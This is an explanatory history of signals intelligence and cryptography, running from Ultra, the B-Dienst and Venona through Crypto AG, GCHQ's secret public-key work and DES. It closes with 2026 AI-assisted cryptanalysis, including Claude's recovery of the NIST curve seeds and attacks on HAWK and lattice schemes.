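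Convoy ON 166 shows what happened when Bletchley Park and the B-Dienst were both reading enemy signals well. On 17 February 1943 Bletchley Park read an order that moved a U-boat group, and the Allies sent the convoy south to avoid it. The next day the B-Dienst reported the convoy's position. That night, within half an hour, Dönitz's headquarters ordered two groups across the convoy's path and formed a third to block the way south. Bletchley Park read the first of these orders on the 19th, and the convoy turned further south. It read the order for the third group on the 20th, but by then a U-boat had made contact. In a six-day battle the U-boats sank 15 ships and lost two of their own.

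The B-Dienst also read many of the daily Allied reports estimating U-boat positions. These estimates drew on Ultra, so the Germans were receiving some of its results in disguised form, but they did not infer from the reports that the Allies had broken Enigma.

### How the Allies found out, and why it took so long

The sudden moves against ON 166 alarmed the Atlantic Section, the American naval codebreakers who worked on U-boat traffic, and they warned the fleet's headquarters on 26 February. They could not prove anything, because Germany might have learned of a convoy from agents, aircraft, prisoners or the convoy's own radio signals. U-boats also often missed the convoys they expected because the Allies had diverted the ships, which made German intelligence look worse than it was.

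*Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, another part of the US Navy history, describes how the proof finally came. On 8 May convoy HX 237 seemed to be on a safe route round a patrol line, but the U-boats swept south-east and found it. Three of the German messages were doubly enciphered for officers only. The Americans tried variations on the German for "an expected convoy" as a crib, and found that one message gave a position of 43°57′N, 48°25′W at 11:30 p.m. on 6 May.

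To find the source, they needed the Allied messages about the convoy, which they had not been receiving. Once they had access to the files, they found that an escort had reported the position 43°56′N, 48°27′W at exactly that time, in Naval Cipher No. 3. The German position differed slightly because the Germans had given the centre of a square on their own chart. The Allies introduced a new cipher, No. 5, on 10 June.

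The Allies could have acted much earlier. According to The Independent's *Revealed*, Bletchley Park had discovered by November 1942 that Germany was reading the cipher, and the US Navy history confirms that the British had recorded cases of this before May 1943. The history gives several reasons for the delay. The most revealing German messages were the hardest to read, the two navies' communications were so complicated that nobody knew exactly who had sent what, and the navies did not cooperate closely enough. Officials were also reluctant to pay for a large change without certain proof. The German army had kept its own messages from the specialists who judged Enigma, and the American analysts similarly could not see the convoy files until someone gave them access.

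The Allies therefore made several of the same mistakes as the German investigators. But they had the great advantage of being able to read what the enemy was telling its U-boats. In May and early June, when the U-boats were losing the battle, Dönitz's headquarters became careless and sent them far more information from decrypts. These messages gave the Allies the evidence that led them to cut off the headquarters' best source. The Americans confirmed that the Germans had also read messages in the new cipher, No. 5, in October and again in November 1943.

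### How much difference the decrypts made

Rohwer calculated the share of North Atlantic convoys that U-boats found in different periods. His figures suggest that Allied decrypts had a large effect, but the B-Dienst's success at reading Allied codes was also changing.

| Period | Allied reading of U-boat messages | German reading of convoy messages | Convoys found |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | Mostly without delay | Limited | 4% |
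| Rest of 1941 | Usually with short delays | Limited, with long delays | 18% |
| July to December 1942 | None until December | Extensive | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often without delay | Interrupted | 20% |

About 24 U-boats operated on these routes in late 1942, only a few more than in late 1941, so the number of U-boats alone does not explain the increase. But the Allies had lost the ability to read U-boat traffic just as Germany was reading the convoy cipher best, and in January 1943 the situation reversed. The last two rows therefore reflect the combined effect of Allied and German codebreaking. The difference between the two periods of 1941 probably better shows the value of fast decrypts.

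The blackout also contributed less to the disaster of 1942 than its dates suggest. In the first half of the year, most U-boats operated alone off the American coast, where they found poorly protected ships and had little need for radio. Rohwer thinks the blackout had only limited consequences until July, when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes.

HistoryNet credits Ultra alone with the fall in sinkings in 1941, because no new technology, extra escorts or wider air cover could account for it. This is a reasonable argument for the summer, though American warships were helping to escort convoys by the autumn. HistoryNet makes a more cautious claim about 1943, when the Allies also had more escorts, small aircraft carriers, long-range aircraft and better radar. In the first twenty days of March that year, four eastbound convoys lost 40 of their 202 ships. The Naval Historical Review (2007)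 notes that the British were frequently reading Enigma without delay during the great convoy battles of that period. But about 60 U-boats were on the routes in early March, often leaving no gap to steer a convoy through.

In May the Allies sank so many U-boats that Dönitz withdrew from the North Atlantic, a few weeks before the B-Dienst lost Naval Cipher No. 3. Rohwer still ranks Ultra first among the causes of the U-boats' defeat, and believes the turning point would have come months later without it, perhaps too late for an invasion of France in June 1944. Knowles thought Britain might have been beaten without it. Beesly, who had used the decrypts every day, thought the Allies would still have won, but later and with the loss of many more lives and ships.

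## Cold War codebreaking: Venona, Soviet agents and rigged machines

John Cairncross gave Ultra intelligence to the Soviet Union while Britain was hiding it from Germany. He was a Foreign Office official who used his knowledge of foreign languages to get transferred to Bletchley Park. There he passed Moscow decrypts from Tunny, an advanced German cipher machine that senior commanders used. KGB archives credit him with 5,832 documents between 1941 and 1945, according to Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross*. This total includes papers from his other wartime posts.

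Moscow distrusted most of this material until 1943. That year, decrypts of German air force messages reportedly helped the Soviet air force destroy more than 500 German aircraft on the ground around the time of the Battle of Kursk. How much the decrypts contributed to the victory is disputed, and a 1995 letter to The New York Review of Books objected to the idea that Cairncross had decided the battle. But Cairncross could tell Moscow where the decrypts came from, so the Soviet government knew that Britain was reading high-grade German ciphers about thirty years before the public did. This did not harm Ultra during the war, because the Soviet Union also wanted Germany to keep trusting its machines.

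### Why a one-time pad is unbreakable

Soviet diplomats and spies protected their telegrams with one-time pads. As with JN-25, a clerk replaced each word or phrase with a number from a codebook, then disguised the number by adding random digits without carrying. The Soviet code numbers had four digits, and the random digits came from a page of the pad. Only the receiver had a copy of the page, and nobody was supposed to use it again.

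Suppose a codebreaker intercepts the number 1711. If the pad digits were 7508, the code number was 4213. If they were 3081, it was 8730. Each of the 10,000 possible code numbers fits exactly one set of pad digits, and because the digits are random, every set is equally likely. Trying every key would therefore produce every possible message of the right length, with no sign of which was real. A crib reveals only the pad digits under the guessed words, and those digits are never used again, so it does not help to decode anything else.

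Using the same digits twice ruins this protection. Suppose another clerk adds 7508 to the code number 8630 and sends 5138. The codebreaker subtracts 5138 from 1711, digit by digit, and gets 6683. This is also the difference between the two code numbers, 4213 and 8630, because the pad digits cancel out. If she guesses that the first code number is 4213, the second has to be 8630. If both numbers often occur in such messages, and the next few pairs also make sense, she is probably right.

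The Soviet factory made this mistake on a large scale. For a few months in early 1942, with the country under great strain from the German invasion, it printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into separate pads, as the American codebreaker Cecil Phillips explains in *Venona*, an NSA and CIA volume (Benson and Warner, 1996). The duplicates often had different page numbers, and different organisations might use them months apart. The codebreakers therefore had to find the matching pages first, and each page gave them only two messages to compare, which some thought was too few.

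### How the Americans read the telegrams

Venona was the last of several code names for the American attack on these telegrams.

1. In February 1943 the US Army set up a small project at Arlington Hall, its codebreaking centre in Virginia. The colonel who ordered it was worried that Moscow and Berlin might make a separate peace. Gene Grabeel, who had recently been a schoolteacher, began sorting thousands of stored telegrams.
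2. That autumn Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found signs of duplicate pages in messages about Soviet trade.
3. In November 1944 Phillips and his colleagues broke into a second cipher system. Its pads shared hundreds of pages with the trade messages, but nobody yet knew that it belonged to the KGB.
4. In 1946 a linguist named Meredith Gardner began working out the KGB's codebook without having seen a copy. On 20 December he read part of a two-year-old message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

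A Soviet precaution had helped the codebreakers with the third step. In the spring of 1944 Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. On 1 May the KGB's clerks began using a new way of showing where on the pad a message started. Benson and Warner think the change was cosmetic, made to please senior officials.

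The Americans never read these messages in real time. NSA's *Venona Story* gives figures for how much they could read and how long it took.

| KGB messages to Moscow | Share read, at least in part | When codebreakers read most of them |
|---|---|---|
| From New York, 1942 | 1.8% (23 messages) | 1953 or later |
| From New York, 1943 | 15% | 1953 or later |
| From New York, 1944 | 49% | 1947 to 1952 |
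| From Washington, 1945 | 1.5% (36 messages) | 1947 to 1952 |

The differences mostly reflect how many duplicate pages each office happened to use, and the messages of 1942 and 1943 also used a harder codebook. When the project ended in 1980, it had produced about 3,000 translations, many with large gaps.

Even old messages were useful for catching spies still at work. They helped the FBI and the British identify Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg, who had passed on atomic secrets, and the British diplomat Donald Maclean. Prosecutors hid the source, as Allied commanders had done with Ultra. At the trial of Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, an FBI agent said the bureau first suspected her because of a confidential informant. Theodore Hall, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, never faced trial, probably because prosecuting him would have exposed the codebreaking.

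### Weisband and Philby

William Weisband, a fluent Russian speaker born in Egypt, joined Arlington Hall's Russian section by early 1945. His colleagues found him friendly and nosy. He asked a secretary to show him anything interesting that crossed her desk. Gardner recalled working out the message about the atomic scientists while Weisband looked over his shoulder. This account comes from Benson (1995), a secret NSA history of Venona that the agency later released in part.

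Venona itself led the FBI to Weisband. The decrypts exposed a Soviet agent named Amadeo Sabatini, who pointed investigators to Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker in California. In April 1950 York told them that he had given aircraft secrets to a man named Bill in 1941 and 1942. York identified Bill as Weisband from a photograph and later picked him out of a crowd. The codebreaking agency suspended Weisband in May. He denied spying and was never charged with espionage, but he served a year in prison for contempt of a grand jury.

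York's story is good evidence that Weisband was a Soviet agent before he became a codebreaker, but not of what he told Moscow afterwards. A KGB officer who defected in 1961 described an agent who had worked in an American deciphering service, supplied valuable information and served a short jail term. He added that the agent might have come from Alexandria, where Weisband was born. Benson wondered whether the description was "too perfect". In a telegram of June 1943, the KGB described an agent called ZVENO, or "link", who had just finished a four-week language course in a Virginia town whose name ended in "-ington" and expected to reach Britain in late July. Weisband's army record fits this closely. Benson thought he was "possibly" ZVENO, while the *Venona Story* treats the identification as settled.

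The evidence about Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, is much stronger. In 1944 he told the KGB that British codebreakers had turned to Soviet ciphers. In October 1949 he arrived in Washington as a liaison officer, where he regularly received copies of Venona translations. The CIA did not get an official briefing on Venona until 1953, and there is no definite evidence that anyone told President Truman. Philby's warnings helped protect some Soviet agents. Maclean fled to the Soviet Union in May 1951, as investigators were closing in on him.

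But the KGB could not take back telegrams that Arlington Hall already had. Weisband could have reported by 1947 that the Americans were reading them, and by then the Soviets had sent nearly all the telegrams that could be broken. Ultra's targets could have ended it by changing their ciphers if they had learned of it in time, whereas Venona continued for another thirty years after the Soviets discovered it. The KGB also had to use Philby's warnings carefully, because suddenly rescuing too many agents might have exposed him.

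Moscow knew about Venona within about three years of Gardner's first success with a KGB message in 1946, and perhaps within months if Weisband reported what he saw. The American government began releasing the translations in July 1995, 49 years after that success. For most of that time, the secrecy kept the story from the American public and the courts, but not from the Soviet government. Parts of it had come out earlier, when Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet courier, told Congress about Currie's warning in 1948, and when Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner, published a memoir in 1986.

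### The Soviet cipher changes of 1948

Arlington Hall was also reading current Soviet messages after the war. Hatch and Benson (2000), in *The Korean War*, describe how it broke ciphers of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry, and produced intelligence comparable to the best of the Second World War. Then, over several months of 1948, the Americans lost access to every one of these systems. The Soviets moved much of their traffic from radio to landlines and introduced new cipher machines. American codebreakers called the loss Black Friday, and Hatch and Benson call it perhaps the most significant intelligence loss in American history. The Americans had still not recovered when the Korean War began in June 1950.

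Many accounts blame Weisband. NSA's *The Days of BOURBON*, a short article on the work against Soviet ciphers, says he "probably" alerted the Soviets. Benson also thinks Weisband played a part, but includes an assessment by Phillips that no single change can be "absolutely attributed" to him.

American officials had looked for a leak in 1948. A navy study that October found no clear evidence of one and concluded that the changes were reasonable security measures. According to Frank Rowlett, who had led the work on Purple, the official inquiry concluded that Soviet security staff had spotted the weakness of their ciphers. This is plausible because the Soviets had good codebreakers who could have tested Soviet ciphers.

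In 1950, two senior American codebreaking officials told the FBI that they had feared a leak because the Soviets changed their domestic ciphers every time Arlington Hall broke into one. If the changes did follow that pattern, ordinary Soviet cipher reviews are a less convincing explanation, since they would not keep coinciding with American successes. But the two men had just learned that Weisband, a member of their own staff, was a suspected spy, which may have affected their memories. A leak from Weisband seems likely, though Soviet reviews could also have contributed to the changes.

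German investigators had blamed spies for losses that codebreaking caused. The American inquiries of 1948 instead concluded that Soviet cipher experts had simply improved their security, while a man who had spied for the Soviets was working in the Russian section.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, sold cipher machines to governments. It made its first deal with the CIA in 1951, according to Gizmodo. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement in Munich and then ran the company together, DW reports. According to SecureWorld, more than 120 countries were customers, including Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American military governments and the Vatican. The two agencies rigged the machines so they could easily read the messages, and made millions of dollars from the sales.

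A rigged machine can still have an impressive number of keys. Suppose a machine has a million billion keys, but a hidden flaw lets anyone who knows about it ignore all but a billion. A computer testing a million keys a second would take about 32 years to try them all, but only 17 minutes if its operator knew about the flaw. German officials had misled themselves about Enigma by judging its security by the number of keys, and Crypto AG's owners could encourage customers to make the same mistake.

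The operation deceived many customers, but not America's two most important rivals, the Soviet Union and China. They never bought the machines, apparently because they suspected the company's Western connections, and they did not need proof to protect themselves.

### Why customers kept buying

Crypto AG came close to exposure several times. In April 1986 a bomb killed American soldiers at a West Berlin nightclub. President Reagan blamed Libya, a Crypto AG customer. To justify air strikes, he publicly described messages between Tripoli and its mission in East Berlin in enough detail to suggest that the Americans had read them. Iran also used the company's machines, so it had good reason to worry.

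In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto AG salesman, in Tehran and questioned him for months about whether the machines were rigged. He did not know that they were. The company paid about a million dollars for his release in January 1993 and then dismissed him. Buehler told his story to journalists, and former colleagues shared their own suspicions. In December 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged the machines.

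A few customers suspended or cancelled contracts, but the company stayed in business until 2018. Iran itself reportedly resumed buying from it. The full story came out in February 2020, when the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television reported on a CIA history from 2004 and German recollections from 2008. The *Post*'s account, *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), takes its title from the CIA history's own verdict. The Guardian (2020) reported that the Swiss government had ordered an inquiry.

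Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, remarked that this was not new. He was right about the rigging, which any government could have known about from newspapers for 24 years. But the secret ownership was new to the public, and it made the earlier reports much harder to dismiss.

The customers had little proof that their machines were rigged, which helps explain why they stayed with the company. Reagan had not said which cipher the Americans had broken or how. Buehler did not know about the rigging, so months of questioning produced no evidence, and his ignorance may even have reassured the Iranians. The company denied the newspaper reports. To settle the matter, a government had to find the flaw in its own machine. That required skilled codebreakers, and many customers were buying from a foreign company because they had few of them. To switch suppliers, they would also have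 needed one they could trust more than a firm in neutral Switzerland.

The German navy had a similar problem with Enigma, but it could have improved its own machine. When a Crypto AG customer asked the company for a better machine, the request went to the people who were reading its messages.

### How much of this was an intellectual advance

Of these operations, Crypto AG depended least on new ideas. Designing a flaw that foreign experts would miss took skill, but the advantage came from controlling a factory and a respected brand. The operation also required deceiving the company's own staff for a long time, and most of them apparently did not know who owned it. Moscow learned about Ultra and Venona from spies, who passed on the results of other people's work, and one well-placed person was enough to reveal an operation that employed thousands.

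The Soviet ciphers that the Americans lost the ability to read in 1948 are harder to judge, because the NSA has redacted much of Benson's account of how the Americans broke them. The public parts suggest that the Americans broke them through analysis and that the Soviets then cut off this access within months, which makes the case a clear example of how quickly such an advantage can be lost.

Venona involved the most impressive intellectual work. The *Venona Story* insists that the main breakthroughs came from analysis alone, although some popular accounts credit a captured codebook. American troops had found a partly burned KGB codebook in Germany in 1945, but nobody recognised its importance until 1953, after the codebreakers had made a new break into the older messages that used it.

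Yet all of this work depended on the factory's mistake, because Venona's codebreakers could make progress only where the Soviets had used a page twice. After 37 years they still marked many passages "unrecoverable" because the pages used to encrypt them had no duplicates. GCHQ's secret discoveries in mathematics, by contrast, did not depend on an opponent's mistake.

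## Ideas held in secret and found again in public

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ wrote two papers on whether two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Enigma, JN-25 and the one-time pad all needed a shared key, and much of the work of using them was getting keys safely to every ship and embassy. Ellis and two colleagues solved the problem with almost no equipment, and GCHQ kept the solution secret until 1997. By then American academics had found it independently.

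### How a public key works

Public-key cryptography splits the key in two. The receiver publishes one part, which anyone can use to encipher a message to her, and keeps secret the other part, which deciphers it. RSA, the best-known version, derives both parts from a pair of prime numbers. The following example uses primes far too small to be secure.

1. The receiver picks the primes 2 and 11 and multiplies them to get 22.
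2. She subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 1 × 10 = 10. She then looks for two numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10. The numbers 3 and 7 will do, since 3 × 7 = 21.
3. She publishes 22 and 3, and keeps 7 to herself.
4. Someone who wants to send her the number 4 raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and divides by 22. The remainder, 20, is the cipher text.
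5. The receiver raises 20 to the seventh power, which gives 1,280,000,000, and divides by 22. The remainder is 4.

An eavesdropper who can split 22 into 2 and 11 can repeat the second step and find the secret 7. Anyone can split 22. But if each prime has a hundred digits, no computer of the 1970s could have recovered them from their product, even though multiplying them is easy.

### GCHQ, Stanford and MIT

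*The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) recounts that Ellis took his inspiration from an unnamed wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The researcher had proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver knew what she had added and could subtract it. This let her help hide the message without sharing any secret with the sender.

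Ellis could argue that a cipher might work this way, but he had no practical method. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found one that was essentially RSA. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to build a shared key by exchanging numbers in the open. Researchers in the United States later made the same discoveries in the opposite order. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea and the key exchange in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced RSA in 1977. According to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile, Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work. The profile also credits them with introducing digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message.

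GCHQ put Ellis's own account online in December 1997, a few days after he died. The agency's claim to the discovery invites some doubt, because it came twenty years late and rested on GCHQ's own files. The security researcher Ross Anderson questioned it, according to a note on an online copy of Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999). But Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie, who had the most credit to lose, accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel. GCHQ's director later released Ellis's two 1970 papers, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

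GCHQ's name for the idea, "non-secret encryption", had reached outsiders before 1997. When the American cryptographer Matt Blaze told a mailing list about Ellis's account, he mentioned that he had occasionally heard "spook-types" use the term (Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*). He had evidently not learned from them what it meant.

### What GCHQ gained

GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its lead. Public-key cryptography protects the user's own messages but doesn't help read anyone else's, so it could benefit Britain only if British services used it. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, GCHQ reportedly hesitated to use it because it was unsure whether the method was foolproof.

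This was a sensible worry, and secrecy made it worse. Codebreakers know an attack works when it produces readable text, but no similar test proves that a cipher is safe. Confidence in a cipher comes from many capable people trying and failing to break it. GCHQ could show its method only to people it had cleared, while any mathematician who read about RSA could try to break it. Secrecy also kept Britain from getting credit for two decades, and the MIT researchers patented their version.

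### How a difference passes through DES

Differential cryptanalysis, by contrast, is a method of attack. IBM came across it in the early 1970s while designing a cipher to protect messages between cash machines and a bank's computer. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977. Don Coppersmith, who helped to design it, published the story seventeen years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994).

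DES enciphers a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds. Each round mixes key bits into half of the block and passes the result through eight tables called S-boxes, each turning six bits into four. Without these tables the cipher would be trivial to break.

The mixing follows a rule called XOR, which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. An attacker soon loses track of a single message as it moves through the rounds, because unknown key bits enter at every table. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker instead traces the difference between two messages. The machine mixes the same key bits into both, so the key bits cancel out in the comparison, much as the digits of a reused pad did in Venona.

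The tables change the difference, but unevenly. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) gives an example from the first table, in which the two inputs differ by 110100, meaning in the first, second and fourth bits. Of the 64 ordered pairs of such inputs, 16 give the output difference 0010, whereas an even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give four pairs to each. Eight of the output differences never occur.

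This unevenness lets an attacker work out the key. Of the input pairs with the difference 110100, only 010011 and 100111 produce the output difference 0100. If an attacker sees that output difference, and knows that the message bits were 000001 and 110101 before the key bits were mixed in, she has cut the 64 possibilities for the six key bits to two, 010010 and 100110. Another pair of messages will usually show which is right.

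In the full cipher she cannot see what happens in the middle rounds, so she has to guess the most likely path for the difference and have pair after pair enciphered until one follows it. The best path repeats every two rounds and holds about once in 234 attempts. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found ways to skip a few rounds at either end, so the path has to hold for only twelve. That happens about once in 234⁶ attempts, so their attack needs roughly 160 trillion messages. She has to choose the contents of them all and get the target's own machine to encipher them. Coppersmith reasonably calls this infeasible.

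Other ciphers were much weaker. Biham and Shamir could break FEAL-8, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, with about 128 chosen messages, and a faster variant of DES with six. An agency that knew the attack in the 1970s would have had an advantage over designers who didn't. The attack was harder to use on intercepted messages, because an eavesdropper cannot choose what other people write. If she knew what the messages said but hadn't chosen them, she needed about 69 billion to break FEAL-8. There is no public evidence that the NSA ever read anyone's traffic this way.

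### The trace in the tables

Coppersmith writes that his team knew of the attack by 1974, called it the "T attack", and designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened America's advantage in cryptography. It is unclear how long the NSA had known about the attack.

The tables were public, but nobody would explain them, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. A Stanford group that included Diffie and Hellman studied the tables in 1976 and worked out several of the design rules. Outsiders knew some of the rules before Coppersmith's article, including one about differences, which required that changing one input bit change at least two output bits. Part of the defence was therefore visible in a published standard for years, but public researchers did not recognise the attack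 it was meant to stop until about 1990.

Once Biham and Shamir had the attack, they could measure how unusual the tables were. Putting the same eight tables in a different order could make DES breakable with about 500 times fewer messages, and random tables made it very easy to break. Even changing one entry in one table could weaken it. Such tables are hard to explain by luck, and these results support Coppersmith's account better than his own word does, since he was defending a cipher he had helped design.

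The suspicion of DES had some basis, however. The NSA had pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine costing $20 million could try every 56-bit key in about a day. The weakness critics could demonstrate was the key length, which was public, and exploiting it required money more than new ideas.

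### How long the leads lasted

All four of these leads ended when outsiders rediscovered the ideas. There is no sign that a spy or a leak played any part, and the insiders confirmed their work only after the outsiders had published theirs.

| Idea | Known in secret | Found in public | Lead | Insiders' confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography in principle | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
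| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 1997 |
| Key exchange in the open | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | at least 16 years | 1993 |

GCHQ's lead shrank as its idea became more practical. It was six years ahead on the principle, which it could not use, but only two years ahead on the key exchange.

The much longer lead in differential cryptanalysis may have depended on how few ciphers outsiders had to practise on. Biham and Shamir say that FEAL, which NTT published only in the 1980s, motivated the first version of their attack. Their first attack, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, was faster than trying every key on versions of DES with up to fifteen rounds, and they later extended it to all sixteen. Bert den Boer had used some of the same ideas against an early version of FEAL in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method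 in 1990, a little before most of Biham and Shamir's papers. Several people had therefore reached the idea within about two years, after at least sixteen years in which nobody published it.

Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir about IBM's earlier work shortly before their 1993 book went to press. They asked whether it was the strongest attack on DES his team knew, and he refused to answer. Shamir later challenged him to say he had found nothing stronger since, and Coppersmith stayed silent, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*.

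The IBM team that kept one attack secret for two decades seems to have missed a related one, linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui developed around 1993. Linear cryptanalysis needs less text and works with messages whose contents the attacker knows but did not choose. Coppersmith described a rule that would have made the tables more resistant to it, and recalled that the rule was not among the design criteria. The NSA may have known more than IBM did.

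### A backdoor that was not there

The NSA's silence about another set of published numbers led people to suspect a secret that almost certainly did not exist. Elliptic-curve cryptography is a newer kind of public-key system based on points on a curve instead of products of primes. In 2000 NIST, the US standards agency, adopted a set of curves with the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b, each with its own value of b. Each b came from putting a 160-bit string, called a seed, through a scrambling function called a hash.

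The hash stopped anyone from choosing b directly. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, and it could have tried one after another until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that people had good reason to wonder, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

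Jerry Solinas, who had produced the seeds at the NSA, said he had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he could not remember the exact words. According to an account Schneier relays in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, he realized he had forgotten them when he tried to reconstruct the seeds so that NIST could show they were harmless. Solinas died in early 2023. That October, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a $12,288 reward for the missing sentence.

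Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced on 16 October that Solinas had misremembered. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock. According to Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026), an employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude without mentioning the joke, and the model solved it in less than half an hour. Earlier searchers, including some at Anthropic, had followed Solinas's story and found nothing.

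*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how Claude solved the mystery. Claude guessed that the NSA had used a standard generator from the 1990s, and noticed that in some seeds every group of 32 bits began with a zero. This would happen by chance only once in 5,810 times, but one common generator always produces it. That generator is as easy to run backwards as forwards, so Claude could work back to the starting values, which were times between May 1997 and April 1998.

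Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The program started from a clock reading of 16 August 1997 and reached the seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, on its 1,842nd try.

He also calculated how much room this left for cheating. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. If the NSA could have picked any of those seconds, and any of the first sixteen suitable curves from each, it had about 2³⁰ choices, or a billion. The most worrying method proposed for hiding a weakness needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. The NSA could still have found a curve with a weakness that affects one in a billion, but that weakness would also have had to go unnoticed through 25 years of public research. Neither Valsorda nor Anthropic can explain why the program passed over about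 half of the usable seeds, though the number skipped is too small to allow much deliberate selection.

Cook thinks the suspicion held back adoption of the curves, and Valsorda says the speculation damaged confidence in sound systems.

The DES tables, Dual_EC_DRBG and the curve seeds looked much alike to outsiders, since each was a set of unexplained numbers from a process that involved the NSA. The DES tables concealed a defence, Dual_EC_DRBG a backdoor and the seeds apparently nothing. An outsider who took official silence as a sign of a secret weakness would have been right only about Dual_EC_DRBG. Solinas's recollection, though honest, was no better a guide to the seeds. Analysing the numbers settled the matter for DES thirteen years after the government adopted it, and for the curves after twenty-six years.

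## The weaknesses in internet cryptography that AI models found in 2026

Claude's work on the curve seeds in October settled an old suspicion. AI models also found new weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. Anthropic published two attacks in July and another on 30 November. Its models and OpenAI's separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, which the companies reported to the US government but did not publish. Rumours in late November often mixed up the published and unpublished findings.

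### HAWK and a shortened AES

On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks devised by Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet released. One was against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green points out that nobody uses HAWK yet, though it had got fairly far in the evaluation for a future standard.

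HAWK belongs to post-quantum cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently and so break RSA (Recht 2026, *Cryptopocalypse*). Nobody has yet built one big enough to do this.

HAWK's security comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points. Two arrows can describe a flat grid, because adding and subtracting them reaches every point. In a toy version, the secret key is the pair of arrows (5, 3) and (3, 2). The public key contains only their squared lengths, 34 and 13, and a third number that depends on the angle between them, 5 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 21. Recovering the arrows (or a mirror image that works just as well) from these numbers is very hard in hundreds of dimensions, but it is easy here because the only squares that add up to 34 are 25 and 9, and the only ones that add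 up to 13 are 9 and 4.

Mythos's attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. A scheme has 128 bits of security if the best attack on it takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3 × 10³⁸. With half as many bits, an attack takes 2⁶⁴ steps, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Doubling the key size would make up for the loss, but it would also make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. The attack also ran in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had offered as a challenge.

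Green found it most worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos had combined well-known tools that human specialists could have combined themselves. The attack on HAWK is therefore a good example of an advance that consists of ideas, and a rival with a similar model could easily repeat it.

The other July result improved an attack on a version of AES with some of its rounds removed. AES is the standard cipher that replaced DES. Attacks like this show how much safety margin the full cipher has, but they do not break it.

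### The lattice attack of 30 November

Anthropic announced on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers, judged that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

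The attack needs a quantum computer and runs in quasi-polynomial time. Such an attack can be a great theoretical advance and still be useless. As a simplified example, suppose an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n raised to the power log₂ n. For n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the new one takes 1,024¹⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack is vastly faster, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps are still too many to carry out in practice.

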